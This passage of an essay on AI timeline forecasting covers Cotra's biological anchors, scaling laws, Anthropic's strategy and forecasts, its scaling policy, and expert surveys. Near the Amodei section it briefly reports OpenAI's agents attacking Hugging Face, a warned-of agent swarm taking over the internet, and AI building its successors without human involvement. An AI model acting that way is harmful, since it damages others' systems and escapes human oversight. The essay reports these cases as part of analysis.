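By 2020 Open Philanthropy had a much more detailed forecast, based on the kind of argument that Muehlhauser had distrusted. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody would be able to afford it. She defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast, or by 20% to 30% a year. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that her method treats compute as the main bottleneck because it is much easier to measure than progress towards intelligence.

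Like Moravec and Bostrom, Cotra started by estimating the computing power needed to run a brain. Her central estimate, 10¹⁵ operations a second, fell between theirs. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones. Such a model must first be trained, which takes far more computation than running it. She estimated how much by comparing training with several biological processes, which she called anchors.

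The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby into a fully productive adult. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in that time. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 to get 10²⁷ operations, partly because machines learn much less efficiently than children. The language model GPT-3 had trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes of reading, and DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

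Cotra doubted this anchor. In another example she priced 2.7 × 10²³ operations at $2.25 million, which is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. At that price, 10²⁷ operations would cost about $8 billion, and she thought there was a substantial chance that much less would be enough. If the anchor were right, rich companies could already have built something worth trillions of dollars, so she took their failure to do so as evidence against it.

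The estimate based on evolution is the largest. Cotra assumed that our ancestors' brains, averaged over the history of nervous systems, were about as powerful as a tiny worm's and performed 10⁴ operations a second. With 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, that makes 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ over 10¹⁶ seconds. She thought researchers could probably do better than blind natural selection.

Cotra put most weight, 65%, on three anchors based on existing neural networks. For these, the training compute is a product:

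training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples a model needs depends on its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Cotra expected about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the connections in a human brain, and used measurements of existing models to estimate how many examples a model that size would need. She was least sure about the length of an example, which she called the "effective horizon". A model learning grammar can get feedback on each word almost at once, while one learning to run a long project may get none until the project ends. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and this alone moved her median estimate from 10³¹ operations for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones.

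Her medium-horizon figure was about 3 × 10³⁴. A model that runs at 10¹⁶ operations a second would get there with, for example, 10¹⁴ practice tasks that each last 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours:

10¹⁶ × 30,000 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴

That is about 95 billion years of experience. At 2020 prices, the training would have cost about 3,000 times the world's annual economic output, so nobody could do it until compute became far cheaper and models learned more from the same amount of it.

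The last anchor treats the human genome as the plan for a learning system. A genome holds about 750 million bytes, so a model might need only that many parameters, though each training example might last years. Cotra checked the idea by applying it to mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If it were right, $2.25 million would have been enough to train a system with a tenth of a mouse brain's power to learn new video games quickly. She was sceptical because various attempts to do this had failed.

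### From compute to dates

Cotra then projected three trends: how much companies would spend on one training run, how many operations a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute required. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025 and thought spending would keep growing until the size of the economy limited it. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and that these gains would eventually run out. Under the medium-horizon anchor, they could reduce the compute needed at most a thousandfold.

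Each anchor is a probability distribution that spans many orders of magnitude. For each year, the model calculates the share of each distribution that is affordable, then averages the shares using Cotra's weights. She reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low, so the total cannot reach 100%. *Biological Anchors* gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. People usually quote her 2020 median as 2050.

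These figures relied heavily on judgement. In the same document, Cotra described the factor of 1,000 in the lifetime anchor as somewhat arbitrary, and she chose the weights herself. But she published every assumption along with a spreadsheet, so that people who disagreed could change the numbers and see how the forecast changed. Muehlhauser had complained in 2015 that forecasters almost never made this possible.

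### Whether the anchors say anything about the date

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole method. He cited Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI by about 2010. Moravec was off by only about two years on when supercomputers would reach his estimate of the brain's computing speed, but he was completely wrong about when human-level AI would arrive. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they need given what they know. In his view, forecasters can extrapolate only the first, and not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the prediction.

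He was confident that a skilled designer could build a human-level mind with less compute than a brain uses. He relied partly on his old argument that the brain's parallel power overstates how much a fast chip would need. He also saw no reason why natural selection should have found the most efficient design, so he thought the number of worms that have ever lived had no bearing on how much compute engineers would need. If the current approach was going to take until the 2050s, he expected somebody to invent a better one before then.

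Karnofsky replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the weaknesses critics had found, but did not think the method had to assume that people would build transformative AI with the techniques of 2020. The method estimates what those techniques would cost if nobody found anything better. Better techniques would bring the date forward, so the estimate is a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI is likely to take.

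This is a good defence of the model, but it changes how people should use the result. If 2050 is a rough upper limit, the best guess is earlier, and a funder that treats 2050 as the middle of its range is planning for too late a date. The limit also depends on the assumption that enough training with known techniques would work. Even the evolution anchor could be too low, because it counts the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate the world they lived in.

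### Which numbers were wrong

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extended version of the model in which AI helps to improve AI, and this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Scott Alexander reviewed the results in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

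Cotra had predicted spending and hardware prices quite well. By contrast, a panel of superforecasters, people who had proved accurate in forecasting tournaments, expected in 2022 that the largest training run of 2024 would cost only $35 million. Cotra's large mistake was to underestimate progress in algorithms. She and Davidson had expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%. "Effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra compute on top of gains from hardware and spending, had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they expected.

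A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. It starts with the 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate. Cotra's model gives later dates because it assumes that this growth slows down.

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 2027 | 2024 |
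| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

The choice of anchor moves the date by 25 years at the slower growth rate and by 13 at the faster one, so the growth rate matters more than the anchors. Critics found the anchors strange, but few of them discussed the growth rate. The faster rate also takes AI past the lifetime anchor in 2024. The world economy has not begun to grow by 20% a year, so Cotra seems to have been right to doubt that anchor. The later dates are less reliable, since nobody can increase spending and chip production at this pace indefinitely.

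Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of programs that recognise images. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match an early program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress than this because a narrow test is easier to optimise for than general ability. Measured in doublings, her adjustment explains about a third of the error, and the rest came from the study. As Alexander explains, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

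She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on the algorithms part of the model, which the blogger Nostalgebraist noticed in an early critique. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that she had entered some of the most important trends as single numbers instead of ranges. This made the model's range of dates too narrow, with less than a 10% chance of dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

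When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a forecast of 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging because correcting a couple of inputs produced a reasonable forecast. But "reasonable" here means that it agrees with other current forecasts. Transformative AI has not yet arrived, and the corrected model could still be wrong about the compute required, which is the part Yudkowsky attacked. The new approach he predicted has not appeared so far, and most progress since 2020 has come from larger training runs and better versions of known methods.

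### Whether the forecast misdirected the money

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused Open Philanthropy of acting on timelines that were far too long. He said its staff had told him that the outlook represented by Cotra's report would decide MIRI's chances of funding. He asked for evidence that anyone who expected AI sooner had controlled substantial sums before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

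Several people answered that the funder had deliberately focused on the possibility that AI would arrive early. One wrote that most of its AI safety money went to work that would matter if AI came within 30 years, partly because staff thought they could do more good in those cases. Another recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by people close to the funder, who took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so publicly. They feared that others would hear that AI was important, but not that it was dangerous, and would join the race to build it.

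The documents of the time mostly support these replies. Karnofsky justified the programme by the chance of AI within 20 years, and Open Philanthropy gave the same reason for its $30 million grant to OpenAI, eight times what it gave MIRI later that year. Yudkowsky's criticism of the funder's public message is stronger. Cotra's draft stated that it did not represent the institution's view, but Karnofsky promoted it in *Forecasting Transformative AI* as the most informative forecast he knew. Readers could easily conclude that the largest funder in the field did not expect transformative AI until 2050.

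It is also too early to call 2050 wrong by Cotra's definition. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* still gave a median of about 2045 for AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. A machine could match people at most desk work years before factories, laws and habits changed enough to allow such growth.

### Cotra's view in November 2026

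Cotra now works at METR, a group that measures AI abilities, and the algorithms she once neglected are central to her argument. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) responded to her METR colleagues' finding that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast as in the previous year, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

Cotra reasoned that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from better algorithms and more compute, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. The easy ideas also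 run out sooner. She roughly estimated that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that staff informally reported.

If better AI speeds up researchers further, and they use that speed to improve AI faster, the acceleration compounds. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She did not present this as her median, and METR had withheld most of the evidence it found most informative. The result also depends on how much experiments matter. If they count for twice as much as labour, progress grows only with the cube root of labour. Researchers would then need to be 8 to 27 times as productive to explain the same doubling, and each further gain in their speed would accelerate AI progress less.

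## Anthropic, 2021, and the argument from scaling

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 to build large AI models and study how to make them safe. They expected rapid progress because of a measurement some of them had made at OpenAI. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) found that language models improve by a predictable amount when developers use more compute to train them. Four of the paper's ten authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, became founders of Anthropic. Dario Amodei had earlier advised Holden Karnofsky on his 2016 forecast.

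### A law for prediction errors

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Training lowers its average "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct piece a probability of p, its loss on that piece is −ln p. An average loss of 2.0 corresponds to giving the correct piece a probability of e⁻², or 13.5%.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of text. When they divided the compute in the best way between a larger model and longer training, the loss followed a power law:

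L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. A loss of 2.0 would fall to 1.78, and the model would then give the correct piece a probability of 16.8%. Another tenfold increase would bring the loss to 1.59 and the probability to 20.4%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

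These gains are small for the money but unusually regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network, such as its number of layers, made little difference. A developer could train a few small models cheaply and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. Moravec and Legg had extrapolated how much computing power people would have, and Kaplan and colleagues could also calculate part of what a model would gain from it, namely the reduction in its loss.

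According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the compute used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the power law predicts an 11% fall in loss each year. Partly because of these results, the future founders led the effort to train GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, corrected the 2020 paper's advice on how to use more compute. For ten times as much compute, the 2020 paper recommended a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. The DeepMind researchers found that both should grow about 3.2 times. They thought the earlier team had gone wrong partly by using the same schedule for how much a model adjusts at each step, whatever the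 length of the training run, which made short runs look worse than necessary. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). DeepMind's earlier Gopher had used the same compute for four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of academic knowledge, and Gopher scored 60%.

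Chinchilla's rule let developers get more out of the compute they had, but it required much more text. If compute kept growing tenfold a year, a model trained by the rule would need 140 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) by 2026, and the supply of human writing is limited. Under the 2020 formula, the loss would eventually fall almost to zero, which is impossible because some of what people write is unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues instead fitted a curve on which the loss never falls below about 1.69.

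### From lower loss to human-level ability

In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that simple extrapolation pointed to AI "possibly equaling or exceeding human level performance at most intellectual tasks" within a decade. The power law predicts only a model's loss. To get from it to this forecast, the founders also had to assume that a model with a low enough loss could do most of what people can do.

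There is some reason to believe it. A model that reliably predicts what follows "348 plus 277 equals" has to be able to add, and one that predicts the end of a proof has to follow the proof. But the loss is an average over all text, and most tokens can be predicted without difficult reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand requires it, and the probability a model assigns to the correct answer on those tokens rises from 10% to 90%. Its average loss falls by only 0.002, or about a tenth of 1% of a loss of 2.0. A large gain in reasoning would therefore barely change the loss, while a much larger fall might come from better guesses about names and style.

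Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time. At 95% a step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. Anthropic accepted that large models show sudden, unpredictable changes and gave this as a reason to study them. This unpredictability is also a reason to doubt that anyone can use the loss curve to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

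The founders therefore also relied on experience. In 2019 they thought that AI systems' weaknesses in several areas might turn out to be "walls", including logical reasoning, handling images as well as text, learning quickly and long-term memory. By 2023 they counted reasoning and images among the weaknesses that AI systems had overcome. The weakness in learning new skills over time has lasted longer, and Legg still considered AI systems poor at this in December 2025.

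They also thought there was plenty of money left to spend, since training a model cost far less than the Hubble telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. It did, but two tenfold increases would take a $50 million training run to $5 billion, roughly the price of the collider, and cut the model's loss by about 21%. Further progress would need cheaper hardware, better algorithms or more money than scientific projects get. The money did come, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These cover serving customers as well as training models.

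Developers have since found a way to train for ability more directly. After a model has learned to predict text, they give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reward it for solving them. They also let it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and more time spent reasoning. On an American mathematics competition for strong school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

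Reinforcement learning weakens the objection about loss, because developers now reward models for success at the task itself. It also reduces the need for human text. But it works best when answers are easy to check, and much valuable work, such as running a company or choosing a research direction, gives slow and ambiguous feedback. Cotra tried to account for this difficulty with her "effective horizon".

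### Why the founders built frontier models

In *Core views*, Anthropic justified starting a laboratory by combining the forecast with the claim that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well. If AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within ten years, safety researchers had little time. Anthropic thought they would learn fastest from experiments on "frontier" models, the most capable of their day.

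It gave several reasons. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only with capable models. Examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers using written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides. Researchers also need to learn how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, experiments on them are probably the only evidence that would persuade other people.

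Scaling gave the founders an answer to Andrew Ng's objection that nobody could work usefully on machines of unknown design. If human-level AI will be a larger version of what already exists, researchers should be able to learn something about it by studying existing models. Yudkowsky could not make this argument in 2000, when he expected to write a seed AI by hand.

Still, the argument shows only that safety researchers need access to frontier models. OpenAI and DeepMind already had such models and employed safety researchers. Anthropic wrote that the work needed an institution that would also "prioritize safety". This implies that the existing institutions did not prioritize it enough, but Anthropic did not argue the point. Another way to provide access is to let outsiders into the laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of independent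 evaluators access similar to an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. No laboratory offered such access in 2021, so the founders could not have relied on it.

In the same essay, Amodei also weakened the original case. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". If so, Anthropic probably learned little about those risks from its frontier models in its first two years. The early work may still have been worthwhile, since building a skilled research staff takes time.

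The founders also wanted to influence other AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the plan a "Race to the Top": Anthropic adopts good safety practices, and competition pushes other companies to copy them. He asks recruits who join because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

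### Amodei's dates

In its 2023 forecast, Anthropic said its view that AI would progress rapidly was more likely than not to be right, but allowed that the whole picture might be "completely wrongheaded" and that working on AI might have biased its staff. Amodei has since given nearer and more specific dates.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he claimed more modestly that AI writes most of the code at major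 AI companies.

Amodei published another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026. He wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. In September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Amodei warned that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

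| Forecast made | Expected development | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI may match people at most intellectual tasks | By about 2033 | Open |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 | Amodei has not announced its arrival |
| March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code, then essentially all | September 2025 and March 2026 | Too early for the economy as a whole, much closer at AI companies |
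| January 2026 | AI may build the next generation by itself | 2027 or early 2028 | Open; Amodei says AI cannot do it yet |
| September 2026 | A swarm of agents could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Open |

Most of these forecasts are about what could happen, so they are hard to prove wrong. Almost any outcome would be consistent with "as early as 2026, or much later". The prediction about code was bolder. Its dates were too early, but it was right about the direction and roughly right about the speed. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei still thought the country of geniuses was only a few years away.

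Amodei's company sells AI, which is a reason to discount his optimism about what AI will soon do. But he also uses his forecasts to argue for laws that would restrict the company, so his optimism should not be discounted too heavily.

### Whether safety-minded laboratories speed up the race

If safety researchers have too little time, a new laboratory with excellent models may leave them with even less, because it attracts investors, shows rivals what is possible and gives them a competitor to beat. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI faced the same objection, and OpenAI's founders had started their laboratory partly because they feared DeepMind. So by 2021 there was good reason to expect that another safety-minded laboratory would provoke the others to compete harder.

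Anthropic tried to avoid speeding up AI development. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it only once the gap with public models had narrowed. It also generally does not publish research that makes models more capable. But in November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, so Anthropic apparently sped up its main rival even while holding Claude back.

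Critics say Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier forward, yet it later released models that it described as doing so. In a note on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak complained that Anthropic had ignored the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also found no explanation of why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. The pressure has since grown. According to Rijo, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, twelve times what it had been a year earlier.

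Amodei admits that leading the field speeds it up, but argues that the size of the danger depends on how companies build AI, and that Anthropic can make the danger smaller than it would be without the company. He adds that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave AI to authoritarian states. He also says that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

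The dispute is about how much Anthropic's entry raises the risk of disaster by adding competition, and how much its example lowers that risk. Suppose the chance of a disaster would be 20% without Anthropic, and the extra competition raises it to 24%. Anthropic's example would then have to cut the danger from the whole industry by a sixth to offset its own entry. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei's hiring stories suggest that rivals take an interest in good practices, but they do not show how much safer those rivals become. The independent evaluators are a better example, because a White House accord recommended similar steps across the industry after Anthropic had committed to them.

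In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. He considers even its best safety practices "woefully inadequate", so rivals who copied them perfectly would still be unsafe and would reach superintelligence sooner. He also points to Amodei's admission that the Race to the Top works to some extent from second place. If that is true, Anthropic could give up some speed without giving up all its influence.

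Anthropic's own rules suggest a limit to that influence. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, explains that earlier versions committed the company to reducing the danger from its models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Amodei expects rivals to follow Anthropic's example, while the policy plans for rivals who do not. Both expectations may be correct, because companies will copy an easy safeguard to win recruits but are unlikely to copy a pause that would lose them the lead.

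The policy does commit Anthropic to delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. The second is when all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither condition holds in a close race with careless rivals, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. OpenAI's old promise to help a safer project had a similar weakness, since OpenAI would judge whether it applied.

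### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI

In an amendment to its share prospectus on 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Core views had predicted in 2023 that AI would help with AI research and might make the final stage of progress especially fast.

The definition requires AI to progress at twice the baseline rate, making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means that effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Under the 2020 power law, the loss would then fall by about 20% in a year instead of 10%.

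Anthropic must observe or expect this rate, which must be at least double the fastest it has observed over three or more generations of models without significant help from AI in the research. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Alternatively, models meet the threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, given METR's finding that its progress has roughly doubled.

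This strongly supports the founders' forecast of rapid progress, though it does not show that human-level AI is close. It also supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the first version of the prospectus, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its successors with no human involvement or understanding. A company that expects to lose to its rivals if it falls behind will find it hard to stop well short of that point.

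Crossing the threshold brings Anthropic heavier duties, such as an outside review when it redacts important parts of a risk report, but does not oblige it to stop. The policy also recommends that any developer at this level show that it can protect its models even from the most capable states. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet the full recommendations alone.

### Six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the decision as a follow-up to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time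 to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the model's learned numbers) from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the decision's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported a median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its research. Its staff can keep improving their algorithms with the help of existing models and apply what they learn when pretraining starts in January.

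Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. He proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock ran their own calculation with the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Waiting period for every new model | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
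|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

A short wait achieves more than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model and temporarily keeps the best AI out of AI research. The two sets of estimates come from the same model, so they are not independent. They also assume that companies stick to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has offered an experiment.

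In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project estimates that gaining one year would take well over a hundred delays like this one. Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he decided that slowing to 85 rather than 50 would have been a fairer comparison. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small will take many years and probably an agreement with China, so they want to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

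Measuring the delay in days leaves out some of its value. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could prevent a theft or a badly trained model even if powerful AI arrives on almost the same date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

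Investors did not expect the cost to be high. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that shares in Anthropic, by then a listed company, rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

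## The Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts and surveys of experts

Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 without predicting when human-level AI would arrive. He justified the institute by arguing that humanity stood to lose a great deal, whether in this century or a later one. He and others also began asking AI researchers when they expected human-level AI, so people who wanted a forecast no longer had to rely on institute founders and their advisers.

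### An institute that did not need a date

The institute studied existential risks, which are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They included AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war. Bostrom set out the reasoning in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Work that cut the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives on average:

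10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

This result hardly depends on when the danger comes. If extinction threatens in 2140 instead of 2040, the number of future lives at stake falls by only one part in ten million.

The argument depends on counting people who may never be born. Someone who counts only the roughly seven billion people alive in 2013 would calculate that the same reduction in risk saves about 70 lives. That person also has to consider when the disaster would happen, because one in 2140 would kill almost no one who was alive in 2013.

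Even someone who accepts Bostrom's total cannot use it to divide a budget, because nobody can measure a one-in-100-million change in risk, and researchers working on any of the dangers could claim to achieve one. The institute still needed probabilities and dates to decide how much to spend on AI rather than on disease, or in this decade rather than the next.

The institute lasted 19 years. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Its AI governance group had left in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, less than a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT, when interest in its subject was higher than ever. The forecast does not seem to have played a part in the closure. Oxford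 had proved that a university could house this kind of work, but the closure showed how much such an institute depends on the goodwill of a single faculty.

### The first surveys

In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked four groups of people when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

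Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, and their median for the 50% date was 2040. The other groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and 29 of the 100 most-cited AI scientists, and their medians ranged from 2048 to 2050. People who go to AGI conferences have presumably already decided that AGI is worth their time, so the overall median of 2040 depends heavily on who was invited. Luke Muehlhauser relied only on the most-cited scientists in his 2015 review for Open Philanthropy.

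Katja Grace, co-founder and lead researcher of AI Impacts according to TIME's *Katja Grace*, dealt with this problem by inviting everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. She surveyed authors from two conferences in 2016 and 2022. In 2023 she expanded the survey to six publication venues and wrote to about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the answers of the 2,778 who took part that October.

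The team asked when two milestones would become feasible: HLMI, which is a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's, and full automation of labour.

| Year of survey | Respondents | HLMI 50% likely by | Full automation of labour 50% likely by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

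The 2023 respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, two years earlier than the 2022 group had. They gave full automation the same chance by 2037.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier between the summer 2022 and October 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released between the last two. The 2023 survey also recruited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but this does not explain the shift, since researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest.

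Respondents changed their forecasts for particular tasks much less. Grace and her colleagues asked about 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website. For the 32 tasks that were in both surveys, the date by which success was 50% likely became only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it became later. Of the 18 tasks already in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates by 2023, even though the date for HLMI was 14 years earlier. HLMI includes all of those tasks, so respondents do not seem to have reached their date for it by working through what machines still had to learn.

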